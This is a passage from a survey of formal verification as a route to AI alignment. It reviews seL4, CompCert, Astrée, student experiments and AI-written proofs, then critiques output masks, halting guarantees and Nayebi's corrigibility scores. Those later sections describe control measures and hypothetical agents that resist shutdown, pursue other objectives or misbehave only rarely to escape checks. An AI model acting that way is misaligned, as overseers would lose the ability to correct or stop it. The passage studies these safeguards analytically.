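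Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that neither constructing nor certifying an aligned system is generally feasible when the system must work under open-ended conditions. For certification, he cites complexity results, including the one for model checking, and acknowledges that they describe the worst case. For construction, he argues that training methods optimise imperfect substitutes for what people want. But training methods don't produce a proof along with the system, so this evidence doesn't count against the kind of construction Dijkstra proposed. The synthesis results would have supported his claim about construction more directly.

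### Finding an assertion and checking one

Verifying a program usually requires assertions about it, such as loop invariants. Cousot and colleagues compare how hard it is to find assertions with how hard it is to check them. They assume a fixed list of possible assertions. An *analyser* takes a program and outputs an assertion from the list that is true of it. Their verifier, as before, receives a proposed assertion and outputs "true" or "don't know".

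One can turn an analyser into an equally powerful verifier by running it and checking whether the assertion it outputs implies the proposed one. If the list is finite, one can also turn a verifier into an analyser by running the verifier on every assertion on the list and outputting the strongest one it accepts. (This requires some mild conditions, such as that a verifier that accepts two assertions also accepts any assertion on the list equivalent to the two combined.) Finding and checking are therefore equivalent in principle for finite lists, though trying every assertion on a long list could take a very long time.

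For infinite lists, finding an assertion can be strictly harder than checking it. The paper's example is a list containing "halts on the input 0 within n steps" for every number n, along with one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of the step limits by running the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to output the exact number of steps for every program that halts and the always-true assertion for every program that doesn't. Such an analyser would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

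Cousot and colleagues state this result for every infinite list, but their proof covers only the list in the example, and the general claim is too strong. The assertions "has at most n lines" for every n are a counterexample. An analyser can run the verifier on n = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and output the first assertion it accepts, which is also the strongest one. This search always ends because Cousot and colleagues require a verifier to accept at least one assertion about every program, whereas a search for a step limit may never end.

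This asymmetry favours whoever has the assertion. If a colleague knows that a program halts after 4,812 steps, a checker who is told the number can confirm it by running the program that long. Without the number, the checker would have to keep running the program without knowing whether it would ever halt. Builders are often in the colleague's position, as with the invariant of the division program, but a programmer who copies a loop without understanding it has no invariant to pass on. A verifier who has the invariant is as well placed as the builder.

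### Making a problem together with its solution

Multiplying primes is an example of the builder's advantage. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 on paper to get 8,051, but someone given only 8,051 who tries dividing by each prime in turn will find a factor on the twenty-third attempt. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Most experts believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

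We can turn this into a question about software. Let N be a very large number and K a smaller one. A program accepts any whole number from 2 to K and sends an email if that number divides N. Will it ever send an email? If the builder made N by multiplying two primes larger than K, they know the answer is no, because only 1, N and those two primes divide N. They can give the primes to a checker as a certificate. The checker confirms that their product is N and uses a fast standard test to confirm that both are prime.

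Without the certificate, checking is much harder. If a fast method could answer this question for every N and K, we could use it to factor numbers by trying different values of K, halving the range each time, until we found the smallest factor of N.

The builder has this advantage only because they chose N. If someone else supplies N and asks for a program that outputs one of its prime factors, the builder has to factor N or write a program that does. Checking a proposed answer is then the easier task, because it takes only one division and a primality test.

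The makers of an AI system are partly in each position. They can choose among designs and reject the ones they can't prove safe, but they don't choose the work the system has to do, and they can't replace alignment with a specification that is easier to prove. The example would fully support building over checking only if some design that does the required work also had an easy proof, and arithmetic gives no reason to expect that.

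### Rewriting a program so that it complies

It is also possible to take an arbitrary program, change it so that it must obey a rule, and never find out whether the original obeyed it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, studied what this technique, called *program rewriting*, can achieve. A rewriter enforces a policy if it always finishes and satisfies two conditions:

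1. The rewritten program always obeys the policy.
2. If the original program already obeyed the policy, the rewritten program behaves equivalently.

Their first example is a policy that a program never writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. No static checker, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, can decide this for every program. A rewriter can enforce the policy by adding a check before each step that stops the program if the step would write to the boot sector. A program that would never have written there behaves as before.

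A monitor that watches the program as it runs could enforce the same policy, but rewriting can also enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and a program may list the folder's contents but must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor can't detect a violation from a single event, because whether the program breaks the policy depends on how this run compares with one in which the file is missing. Running the program with and without the file side by side doesn't solve the problem, because the two runs may reach the same result by different steps, and the monitor could have to wait indefinitely for one to catch up. A rewriter only has to change the program so that every listing it receives leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file are unaffected, and the others can no longer react to it.

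This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem because the rewriter never decides whether the original program has the property. Testing whether the rewritten program behaves differently from the original could reveal this, but deciding whether two arbitrary programs behave equivalently is undecidable under the usual definitions of equivalence.

Monitors can also act too late. In another of the paper's examples, a service lends a resource to one program at a time. When a program signals that it has finished, the service may lend the resource to another program, and it can't take the resource back. A monitor would need to block the signal if the program was going to use the resource again, but the monitor can't always predict that. If the monitor waits until the program does use the resource again, another program may already have it.

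Rewriting has limits too. No rewriter can enforce the policy "halts on at least one input" if programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs. Suppose one could, and let M be any program. Let M′ be a program that takes a number i and an input x, runs M on x for i steps, halts if M has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. The rewritten version of M′ must halt on some pair, which we can find by trying more and more pairs for more and more steps. We then run M on that x for i steps. If M halts, it obeys the policy. If it doesn't, M′ loops on the pair while its rewritten version halts, so the rewriter changed the behaviour of M′. By the second condition, M′ must have broken the policy, which means that M never halts on any input. This would decide for every program whether it halts on at least one input, which is impossible.

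The second condition protects only programs that already obeyed the policy. A rewriter may replace any other program with one that prints an error message and stops, so a rewritten program can be safe but useless. The policy must also be precise enough for the rewriter to apply it without human judgement. Output masks, which stop a language model from producing forbidden tokens, apply the same idea to AI.

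## What the record of software projects shows

The results on synthesis and model checking describe worst cases, which engineers can often avoid. To compare building and checking on software that people use, we need to know what real projects cost, which mistakes remained, and where they were. The best-documented projects include an operating-system kernel, a compiler, the control software of a driverless train, and an analyser that checks existing flight-control code.

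### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the C code meets an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. They claim that the proof lets them predict how the kernel will behave in every possible situation, provided that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly.

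The proof is much longer than the program. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone (2009), in *Experience Report*, put it at more than 150,000 lines, about 17 for each line of C. Slides by Heiser (2009), another member of the team, break down the effort:

| Task | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing the kernel, as a prototype in the language Haskell | 2 person-years |
| Writing the first C version | 2 weeks |
| Debugging and testing | 2 months |
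| Verifying the kernel | 12 person-years |
| Developing general proof tools and libraries | 10 person-years |

The seL4 project took about 25 person-years in total. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, thinks it could repeat the whole project in less than 10 because the tools now exist. Heiser put the conventional engineering of such a kernel at 4 to 6 person-years, so even a repeat would take roughly twice as much work. The team also argues that its proof cost less than conventional security certification, but that comparison is hard to rely on because the group's website gives the cost of certification as $8.7 million and the slides give it as $87 million.

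Trustworthy Systems counts 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects found 16 of them before verification of the code began in earnest, and verification found most or all of the rest. (Heiser's slides give 160 for verification alone.) Heiser also lists about 150 bugs in the design and about 150 in the specification, so about a third of the mistakes the team found during verification were in the statement of what the kernel should do.

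Both sides of the argument can cite seL4 as evidence. The programmers wrote the C code in two weeks and spent years proving it correct afterwards, which is post-hoc verification. But the program wasn't arbitrary, because they had designed the kernel with a proof in mind and written it in a restricted form of C, without features such as "goto" jumps that make programs hard to reason about. They could also correct the design when a proof failed, as the 150 design bugs show.

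### The CompCert compiler

A compiler can introduce bugs into a correct program by translating it wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve the behaviour of the program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing CompCert alongside compilers that had no such proof.

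Csmith writes random C programs. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, and the C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour, such as dividing by zero, for which a compiler may do anything. Much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these behaviours.

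Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The bugs in unverified compilers were often in the "middle end", where the compiler rewrites a program to make it faster.

CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. The first was in this function:

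```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1, but CompCert produced code that returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the part of CompCert that reads C code, which its developers had not verified. They later extended the proof to cover more of that part.

The proof covered the code behind two other bugs, but its description of the processor omitted the fact that one instruction has room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert therefore generated instructions containing larger numbers, and the assembler (the program that turns assembly code into machine code) rejected those instructions.

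Yang and colleagues found no middle-end bugs in CompCert after testing it for about six years of processor time. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler they tested in which their tool, Csmith, could not find wrong translations. They took this as strong evidence that developing a compiler's optimisations inside a proof framework benefits its users.

The evidence has limits. Csmith did not generate programs with fractional numbers, text strings or recursion, so it could not find bugs that affect only those. Testing also greatly improved the unverified compilers. In an experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 1.9 mistranslated about one in 500. LLVM 2.8, whose developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found, mistranslated about two in a million. Most importantly, the other compilers had no proofs, so the comparison shows the value of having a proof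 but not whether it is better to develop the proof with the program or afterwards.

### Line 14 and the edges of a proof

The control software for line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998, follows Dijkstra's proposal more closely. Its engineers used the *B method*, refining an abstract specification until a tool could translate the result into ordinary code. Patrick Behm and colleagues, who worked on the project, reported in 1999 that about 115,000 lines of B had produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. They reported finding no bugs in the proved software after completing the proofs, either in testing or in the first months of service. The result is impressive, but it comes from the builders, and nobody built the same system another way for comparison.

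Independent reviewers have also found mistakes in verified software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None were in the protocols, the rules of cooperation at the centre of the proofs. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for example where the unverified code handled network messages contrary to the proof's assumptions. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

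These bugs were in the same kinds of places as CompCert's. A proof rules out mistakes in the code it covers, but the specification, the surrounding code and the description of the machine can still be wrong. Building the program and proof together would not remove this weakness, since a builder relies on the same specification and assumptions as a checker.

### The Astrée analyser

The main success of checking finished software is Astrée, a program that analyses C code for *run-time errors*, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Cousot's *The Verification Grand Challenge and Abstract Interpretation* reports that Astrée can prove the absence of such errors in industrial control programs of several hundred thousand to a million lines, taking one or two hours per hundred thousand lines. In 2003 it did this for about 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's primary flight-control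 software.

Astrée is sound, but it can raise false alarms, which are its version of the "don't know" answers discussed earlier. Cousot explains that even a low rate is a problem. If a program contains 100,000 operations that might fail and the analyser can't settle 1 per cent of them, engineers must investigate 1,000 warnings by hand. For some flight-control programs, Astrée raised no false alarms, or none after engineers made minor changes to the code.

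Astrée finds invariants itself, so programmers don't have to supply them. It succeeds partly because it is designed to look for the right kind of invariant. Control software often contains digital filters, which smooth a signal by repeatedly combining its recent values. A simplified filter keeps two numbers, x and y, and at each step replaces x with 1.5x − 0.7y and y with the old value of x. Suppose both numbers start between −1 and 1. An analyser that tracks only a range for each number calculates that x could reach 2.2 after one step and 4 after two, and its ranges grow without limit. It would warn that x might become too large for the computer to store.

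x can't grow without limit. The quantity x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y² is never negative, and substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by exactly 0.7. The pair (x, y) therefore stays inside an ellipse that shrinks at every step. Astrée's developers programmed it to look for ellipses when it analyzes filters, which is enough to rule out the error.

Several restrictions made this possible:

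- **The code:** Astrée accepts C programs that don't use recursion, don't request new memory while running and don't hide changes to variables inside expressions. Without recursion or new memory, it can work out exactly which functions and memory locations a program is using.
- **The kind of program:** Its developers fitted Astrée to control software that repeats a cycle of reading sensors and sending commands. Cousot says that it can't be expected to do as well on arbitrary C programs, because it won't find invariants outside the family it was designed for.
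- **The property:** Astrée mainly proves the absence of run-time errors. A flight-control program that always steered left when the pilot steered right could pass.

The last restriction also saved a lot of work. The definition of the C language already specifies most run-time errors, so nobody had to write a specification of correct flight control.

Astrée is a success for post-hoc verification, because it analysed finished programs without the engineers' help, and they had not constructed a proof alongside the code. This contradicts the strong claim that large programs cannot be checked after they are written. But the engineers had made the programs checkable by keeping to a simple, regular style, and specialists had then spent years fitting the analyser to that style. Astrée therefore supports restricting the form of a program in advance, which is a weaker requirement than building the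 program and its proof together.

### Ten students and two algorithms

None of these projects compared building and checking directly. Runge, Thüm and colleagues did so in a small experiment, reported in *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification* (2020). They asked ten students on a software quality course to write and verify two short programs, one that finds the largest element in a list and one that computes a quotient and remainder, like the division program derived earlier.

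Each student wrote one program with each method. For construction they used CorC, the predecessor of CorC 2.0. For post-hoc verification they wrote ordinary Java and verified it with KeY, which CorC also uses internally. The researchers supplied the precondition and postcondition, and the students had to find the loop invariant. The students had 30 minutes for each program. The researchers saved the code each time a student tried to verify it, which produced 347 snapshots.

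| Result, out of ten programs for each method | Post-hoc verification (KeY) | Construction (CorC) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 8 | 4 |
| Correct and verified | 2 | 3 |
| Minor defects | 1 | 3 |
| Major defects | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 2 |

Students wrote correct code more often with post-hoc verification. Six of their programs for KeY had no defects when they first tried to verify them, compared with one for CorC, although some CorC users began verifying before they had finished. The difference in the number of verified programs is too small to be meaningful. Students fixed similar shares of their initial defects, three out of four with KeY and twelve out of fifteen with CorC, excluding one hopelessly wrong program for each method.

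Most students failed because of the invariant. With KeY, nobody verified a program at the first attempt, even when the code was correct, because the invariants were wrong or too weak. Some students didn't realise this and changed the code instead. One wrote up to ten correct versions of a program without finding an invariant that KeY could use. Another kept switching between reading the list forwards and backwards, when the problem was that the invariant didn't state which elements the loop had already examined.

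Dijkstra's method is supposed to prevent this by making the programmer find the invariant first. But only two students reported starting with the specification in CorC, and two others said they wrote the program first and specified it later. The study therefore tests CorC, a tool designed for construction, more than it tests Dijkstra's method.

The students still thought that CorC was better for avoiding or fixing defects, because it linked each failed proof to a particular statement. For verification, five would choose CorC and four would choose KeY, the latter mostly because they knew Java's syntax. Runge and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to larger programs or to experts. The unequal group sizes, unfamiliar editor and short time limit also make the comparison less reliable.

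*Scaling Correctness-by-Construction* (Bordis, 2025) summarises this study together with a similar one from 2021, for a total of 23 students. With both tools, students again wrote correct programs that they couldn't verify in time, often because the invariant was too weak, and most preferred CorC's more detailed feedback.

### How long the proofs take to check

The developers of CorC also compared how much computer time CorC and KeY alone take to verify programs. In 2019 they gave both tools the same specifications for eight textbook algorithms. Neither tool could verify binary search automatically, and CorC was faster on all of the other seven. The largest difference was for an algorithm that finds a pattern in a text, which took nearly a minute with CorC and more than 24 minutes with KeY alone.

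The advantage did not persist on larger, object-oriented programs. Bordis gives figures for the three CorC 2.0 case studies, which cover 40 methods (named pieces of code) from a bank account, an email client and a lift controller. CorC verified all 40 and KeY verified 34. Of those 34, CorC was faster on 22 and KeY on 12. On average, CorC was about 18 per cent faster on the email client but 24 per cent slower on the lift controller, and Bordis found no overall trend.

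These averages may understate the benefit of construction, since they leave out the six methods that KeY couldn't verify at all. Splitting a proof into small pieces seems to help the prover finish, but the comparison does not count the time people spent writing the extra conditions that CorC needs between steps.

### What practitioners find difficult

A study of students working for half an hour can't show what limits the use of proofs in industry. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who had experience proving that code meets a specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-one of the 30 worked in universities or the public sector, but most interviews covered industrial projects.

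The interviewees valued proofs mainly for finding bugs and for critical software. Of the 29, 22 cited how critical the software is as a main reason to verify it, and 10 raised whether the benefits justify the cost. Nineteen thought the work requires a lot of expertise. The interviewees had chosen to work on verification, and 17 of the original 30 helped develop the tools they used, so practitioners as a whole may be less enthusiastic.

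The interviews give mixed evidence on the choice between building and checking. Some interviewees recommended starting verification early because code structure greatly affects how hard a proof is, and five had rewritten existing code to make a proof succeed. But 12 raised the problem of maintaining proofs, which may fail when the code changes even if the new code is correct. For example, replacing the division program derived earlier with the version that counts upwards using p gives the same answers but requires a new invariant. Building the proof along with the program therefore means redoing parts of it every time the design changes. For this reason, some interviewees preferred to verify code that had stopped changing, and Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the advice to start early.

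Writing the specification was sometimes harder than proving that the code met it, which surprised the researchers. Eleven interviewees thought that verification works only when the requirements are clear. One said that the bottleneck was putting an intention into words, formal or otherwise. Another found specifications harder to understand than code, which makes them hard to review by reading. Interviewees also had to decide how much to specify, because a weak specification may not be worth proving and a strong one may be too hard to prove.

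### Proofs written by AI

Eight of the interviewees hoped that AI would help by writing specifications and proofs. Benchmarks give some idea of how well it writes proofs. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of those in Dafny, a language with a highly automatic prover, 44 per cent of those in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27 per cent of those in Lean, a proof assistant that leaves more of the proof to its user. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better. But the test gives the models a finished specification, which is the part that Brugger's interviewees often found hardest.

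A larger demonstration came in August 2026. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, a preprint by Jason Hickey, describes how he directed five AI agents for five weeks using consumer subscriptions. The agents produced a large collection of mathematical proofs, a verified compiler for a small language, software to run several tasks at once, and a design for a computer chip. Lean checked the proofs, and Hickey read none of them.

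He is careful not to overstate how much was verified. The chip design he first submitted has 902 circuit elements that store one bit each. Of these, 288 came from designs checked in Lean, and AI agents wrote the code for the other 614 directly. Tools other than Lean checked that later versions of the design matched earlier ones. Nobody has tested the chip, because the manufacturer doesn't expect to deliver it until May 2027.

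Five weeks, compared with seL4's 25 person-years, suggests that producing proofs now takes far less effort. But the two systems are very different, and seL4's total included inventing many of the tools. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods who has worked on such systems since the 1990s, and he claims only to have shown that the feat is possible. The project still took much of his own time. Over nearly five days that he measured in detail, he was engaged with it for about 37 hours, or more than seven hours a day, counting gaps of up to twenty minutes as engagement.

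*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* also argues that verification makes AI-speed development cheaper overall, but the evidence for this is weak. Hickey measured the extra cost of verification and withdrew the figure the same day, because a second measurement changed it by a factor of 52. He had claimed to avoid costs of 10 to 100 times the ordinary amount, but one of his three measurements fell within that range. He now advises against quoting any such ratio.

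Proof checking did not remove the need to catch other kinds of mistake. In two weeks of the mathematical work, the project's error log reached entry 256. The entries included theorems stated in the wrong form and claims that went beyond the measurements behind them. No incorrect proof entered the record, because Lean would have rejected it.

Hickey therefore spent his effort on the specifications. He began by writing an objective in prose, and an AI agent looked for gaps and contradictions in it and then interviewed him about what he meant. The agents then wrote the formal specification and the code. To help him review the result, they also wrote a simpler restatement of each specification and proved that the original implies it. This proof ensures that the restatement doesn't promise more than the agents have proved. But if Hickey forgot a requirement and the interview didn't bring it out,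 the specification would omit it, and the restatement could be accurate without revealing the gap.

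## AI systems built to meet a formal specification

The projects above produced ordinary software. Premise 4 of the argument for building is that engineers could construct AI systems in the same way. Melo and colleagues gave the most explicit method for doing so, which is to assemble a system from proven parts, block any output that a judge function rejects, and force the system to stop.

### Assembling proven parts

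Melo and colleagues start with a finite set of models that have the desired property and operations that preserve it. Any system built by applying these operations to these models a finite number of times also has the property. The reasoning is similar to that for a loop invariant, because the property is true at the start and every step preserves it.

The paper's example is a neural network. Each layer does a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. Stacking finitely many layers preserves this property. But a network can halt every time and still give terrible answers, and the paper names no operation that preserves alignment.

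Components that each meet a specification may not meet it when run one after another. Suppose the judge function accepts an output exactly when it differs from the input by at most 1. A component that adds 1 always passes, but two of them in a row add 2 and always fail. More realistically, a program that summarises a patient's record for the patient's doctor may be acceptable, and so may a program that emails whatever text it receives to a mailing list. If the first program's output is fed into the second, the patient's medical information goes to everyone on the list.

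Hoare's sequence rule handles this by requiring an intermediate condition that the first part guarantees and the second part relies on. If each of the two components may change its input by at most ½, the pair passes the original test. So composition works when each part has a written specification and these together imply the specification of the whole. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry noted in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first released in 2016) that engineers had theories of this kind for digital circuits and embedded systems but not for AI-based systems.

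Melo and colleagues emphasise that their method yields infinitely many provably aligned systems, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because infinitely many systems can be aligned without being useful. If the judge function always accepts a refusal, the programs that wait *n* steps and print "I can't help with that", for every number *n*, form such a family.

### Masking unacceptable outputs

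The second part of the recipe applies to any model that always halts. The system runs the model and passes the input and output to the judge function. If the function returns true, the user receives the model's output. Otherwise, the user receives a default output that the function accepts. In the simplest example, a network should output the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network could output 1.7, so a final step changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below 0 to 0.

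This guarantee is sound. Like the program rewriters described earlier, the mask makes the system comply without anyone determining whether the original model did. The mask needs a judge function that always returns an answer and an acceptable default for every input. Melo and colleagues assume that an acceptable output always exists. If refusing is always acceptable, a refusal can serve as the default for every input. An autopilot in a descending aircraft has no harmless refusal, so the system might have to search for an acceptable output during the descent.

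The mask fits awkwardly with the paper's conclusion that developers should not impose alignment on an arbitrary model afterwards. The mask does this itself, since it accepts any halting model, regardless of its training, and engineers design only the wrapper in advance.

This design shifts most of the difficulty to defining the judge function, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main practical problem. In the cat example, a network that outputs 0.5 for every picture passes, because 0.5 is a valid probability. A judge function that rejected wrong answers would have to recognise cats itself, which would make the network unnecessary. The mask is most useful where an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with the prime factors of a large number.

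Rice's theorem also applies to the judge function when a model writes software. If the rule is that no program the model writes may ever send an email, the judge function has to decide a behavioural property of arbitrary programs, which no algorithm can do in every case. The standard way around this is to accept only programs that come with a valid proof that they follow the rule.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, compares the mask to Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trained to detect and block harmful outputs. A trained filter is another network that nobody has proved correct, so masking with it guarantees only that every output passed the filter. The paper draws the same distinction between its guarantee and learned methods, which depend on the coverage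 of their training data.

### What a guarantee of halting adds

A judge function can't assess an output that never arrives, so the last part of the recipe forces the system to stop. A single pass through a network always finishes, but a language model keeps adding tokens until it produces one that marks the end, which might never happen. Developers therefore cap the number of tokens. An agent runs the model inside another loop, which needs its own cap.

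Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, a parameter inside the model could change as the model runs, until the model reaches a final state that no input can move it out of. The journal version discusses models that reason at length before answering. Developers can prolong this reasoning by suppressing the token that ends it and adding the word "Wait". A model in a final state would respond to every "Wait" with another end token.

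Both versions claim that guaranteed halting makes the other nontrivial properties of such systems decidable, including alignment. This is false if inputs can be of any length, as the strange adder described earlier shows. The claim is true if one limit on the number of steps applies to all inputs, as with the fixed deadlines discussed earlier. A fixed counter sets such a limit, but the abstract's requirement that the system stop "in finite execution steps" does not.

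A useful time limit would have to be far smaller than the one Melo and colleagues propose as tractable, "such as 2^80" steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to run that many. Within the same limit, a machine that reads one bit per step could receive about 2^(2^80) different inputs. Melo and colleagues accept that checking may remain impractical, and they state that halting does not make a system aligned.

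Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the judge function checks only the final report, the agent may already have transferred the money. The mask therefore has to be inside the loop, where it can block any action before the agent takes it. Even then, the judge function must consider the whole history to catch a harmful series of individually harmless actions.

The journal version adds a proposal to build halting into the system's goals. The system's score is U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time t until it exceeds every possible reward. For example, if no reward is above 100 and the penalty after t steps is e^(0.1t), the penalty exceeds the largest reward from step 47. The paper states that this mathematically guarantees eventual halting. But the paper is about the danger that a trained model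 pursues something other than the objective it was given, and the penalty influences only a system that actually maximises U, whereas a step counter outside the model will stop it whatever it pursues.

The journal version also corrects a mistake in the preprint, which gave the verifier's "computability", instead of its non-computability, as the resolution of the paradox in the proof. But it introduces a new mistake by listing "Does this neural network-based AI ever reach a certain internal state?" as a question that Rice's theorem covers, although the question is not about behaviour.

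### A smaller target than alignment

A judge function for everything people value may be infeasible, so some researchers aim for a narrower property. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) chose corrigibility, meaning that an agent stays open to correction and shutdown. He used the five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues listed in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the off switch, must not try to get the switch pressed, must pass these traits on to any agents it creates, and must otherwise pursue its task.

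Nayebi proves that no single reward score can secure all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. He therefore gives the agent five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. Their weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety score.

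In the simplest version, the agent moves once. It can act, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person's approval. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. Suppose that the task score lies between −1 and 1, and that the five weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Failing to wait lowers the agent's weighted deference score by 2 × 7 = 14 points. The most it could gain is 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task, a total of 13, so waiting is always best.

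The arithmetic is correct, but it produces an agent that asks permission for everything, so the result depends on the person who answers. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit on average assumes that they refuse any action with a worse expected outcome than shutting down, so a human takes the place of the judge function.

Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds and to scores that a network has learned imperfectly. His theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, which is how much a point in the next round is worth to the agent compared with a point now. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of the margins can't be larger than the weight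 on caution, which is the smallest of the four, so that margin is less than W/4. Therefore 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/9.

Few useful agents would give the next round so little weight. A small γ also weakens the bound, which contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. When γ is below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the bound is meaningful only if the learned scores are almost free of error. A sharper proof might avoid the problem, but the theorem as stated guarantees little about an agent that works for hours.

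Nayebi then considers an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten. No algorithm can decide whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility, for the same reason Alfonseca and colleagues gave for harm, so he limits the question to the first H steps, which he calls a "decidable island". If the agent makes finitely many random choices in that time, a checker can go through every possible run.

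He also makes the stronger claim that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. This is very unlikely to be true for every agent. An agent could guess a solution to an NP-complete puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its probability of misbehaviour would be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the algorithm could also solve NP-complete problems quickly.

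Checking a sample of runs, each H steps long, gives a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a violation within H steps is below about 0.1 per cent, but the runs give no evidence about step H + 1.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Nayebi leaves learning the five scores accurately to ordinary machine learning. Researchers in *certified training* change the training process so that a verifier can prove a property of the finished network. This is usually the property described earlier for image classifiers, that the answer stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount.

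Ordinary training measures the network's error on each picture, while certified training measures its largest error on any permitted variation of the picture. Finding that largest error exactly is usually too slow, so researchers calculate an upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) contrasts this with adversarial training, in which developers train the network on the most damaging variations that an attack program can find. Adversarial training usually makes a network resistant to those attacks but hard to prove anything about.

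The most common upper bounds come from interval bound propagation, described earlier, which represents each node's range by a centre and a radius. To get the next layer's ranges, the method multiplies the centres by the weights and the radii by the absolute values of the weights, then sums each set of products. At a ReLU node, it applies the ReLU function to both ends of the range.

Suppose a small network takes an input x between 0 and 1. Two nodes each compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. Each node ranges from 0 to 1, with centre ½ and radius ½. The output's centre is ½ − ½ = 0, but its radius is ½ + ½ = 1, so the bound runs from −1 to 1. The bound is too wide for the same reason as in the earlier x − x example, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that such excess width increases from layer to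 layer.

Training can remove the excess by changing the network. Let the output be *a* times the first node minus *b* times the second. Each row of this table describes a network that computes the same function, ReLU(x):

| *a* | *b* | True range of the output | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Lowering both weights by the same amount leaves every output unchanged and narrows the bound. Because the ends of the interval are simple formulas in the weights, training can compute which way to shift each weight to narrow it, just as it does to reduce the ordinary error. The verification method stays as crude as before, but training steers towards networks in which large terms don't have to cancel, and the method is accurate on those.

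This is harder in a large network. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) shows that the intervals become extremely wide in a network with random starting weights, which is why earlier methods tightened them slowly over a long schedule. Training of this kind also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported that, when each colour value could change by up to 2 parts in 255, their networks classified about 80 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, and a verifier could certify the right answer for about 63 per cent. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were about 53 and 35 per cent.

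Even with newer methods, the best certified networks still lose more accuracy in exchange for robustness than networks that only resist known attacks, according to the 2026 paper on robust teachers. Interval bounds themselves may not be the cause. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) cites a proof that networks certifiable with interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Good networks of this kind therefore exist, and the difficulty is finding them through training.

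Certified training doesn't produce a proof, so a verifier still has to check the finished network one picture at a time. The approach is closest to the coding rules that made flight-control software easy for Astrée to analyse. It also leaves the hard part of the specification to people, who have to label each test picture. Robustness alone doesn't ensure correct labels, since a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust.

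### A world model, a specification and a verifier

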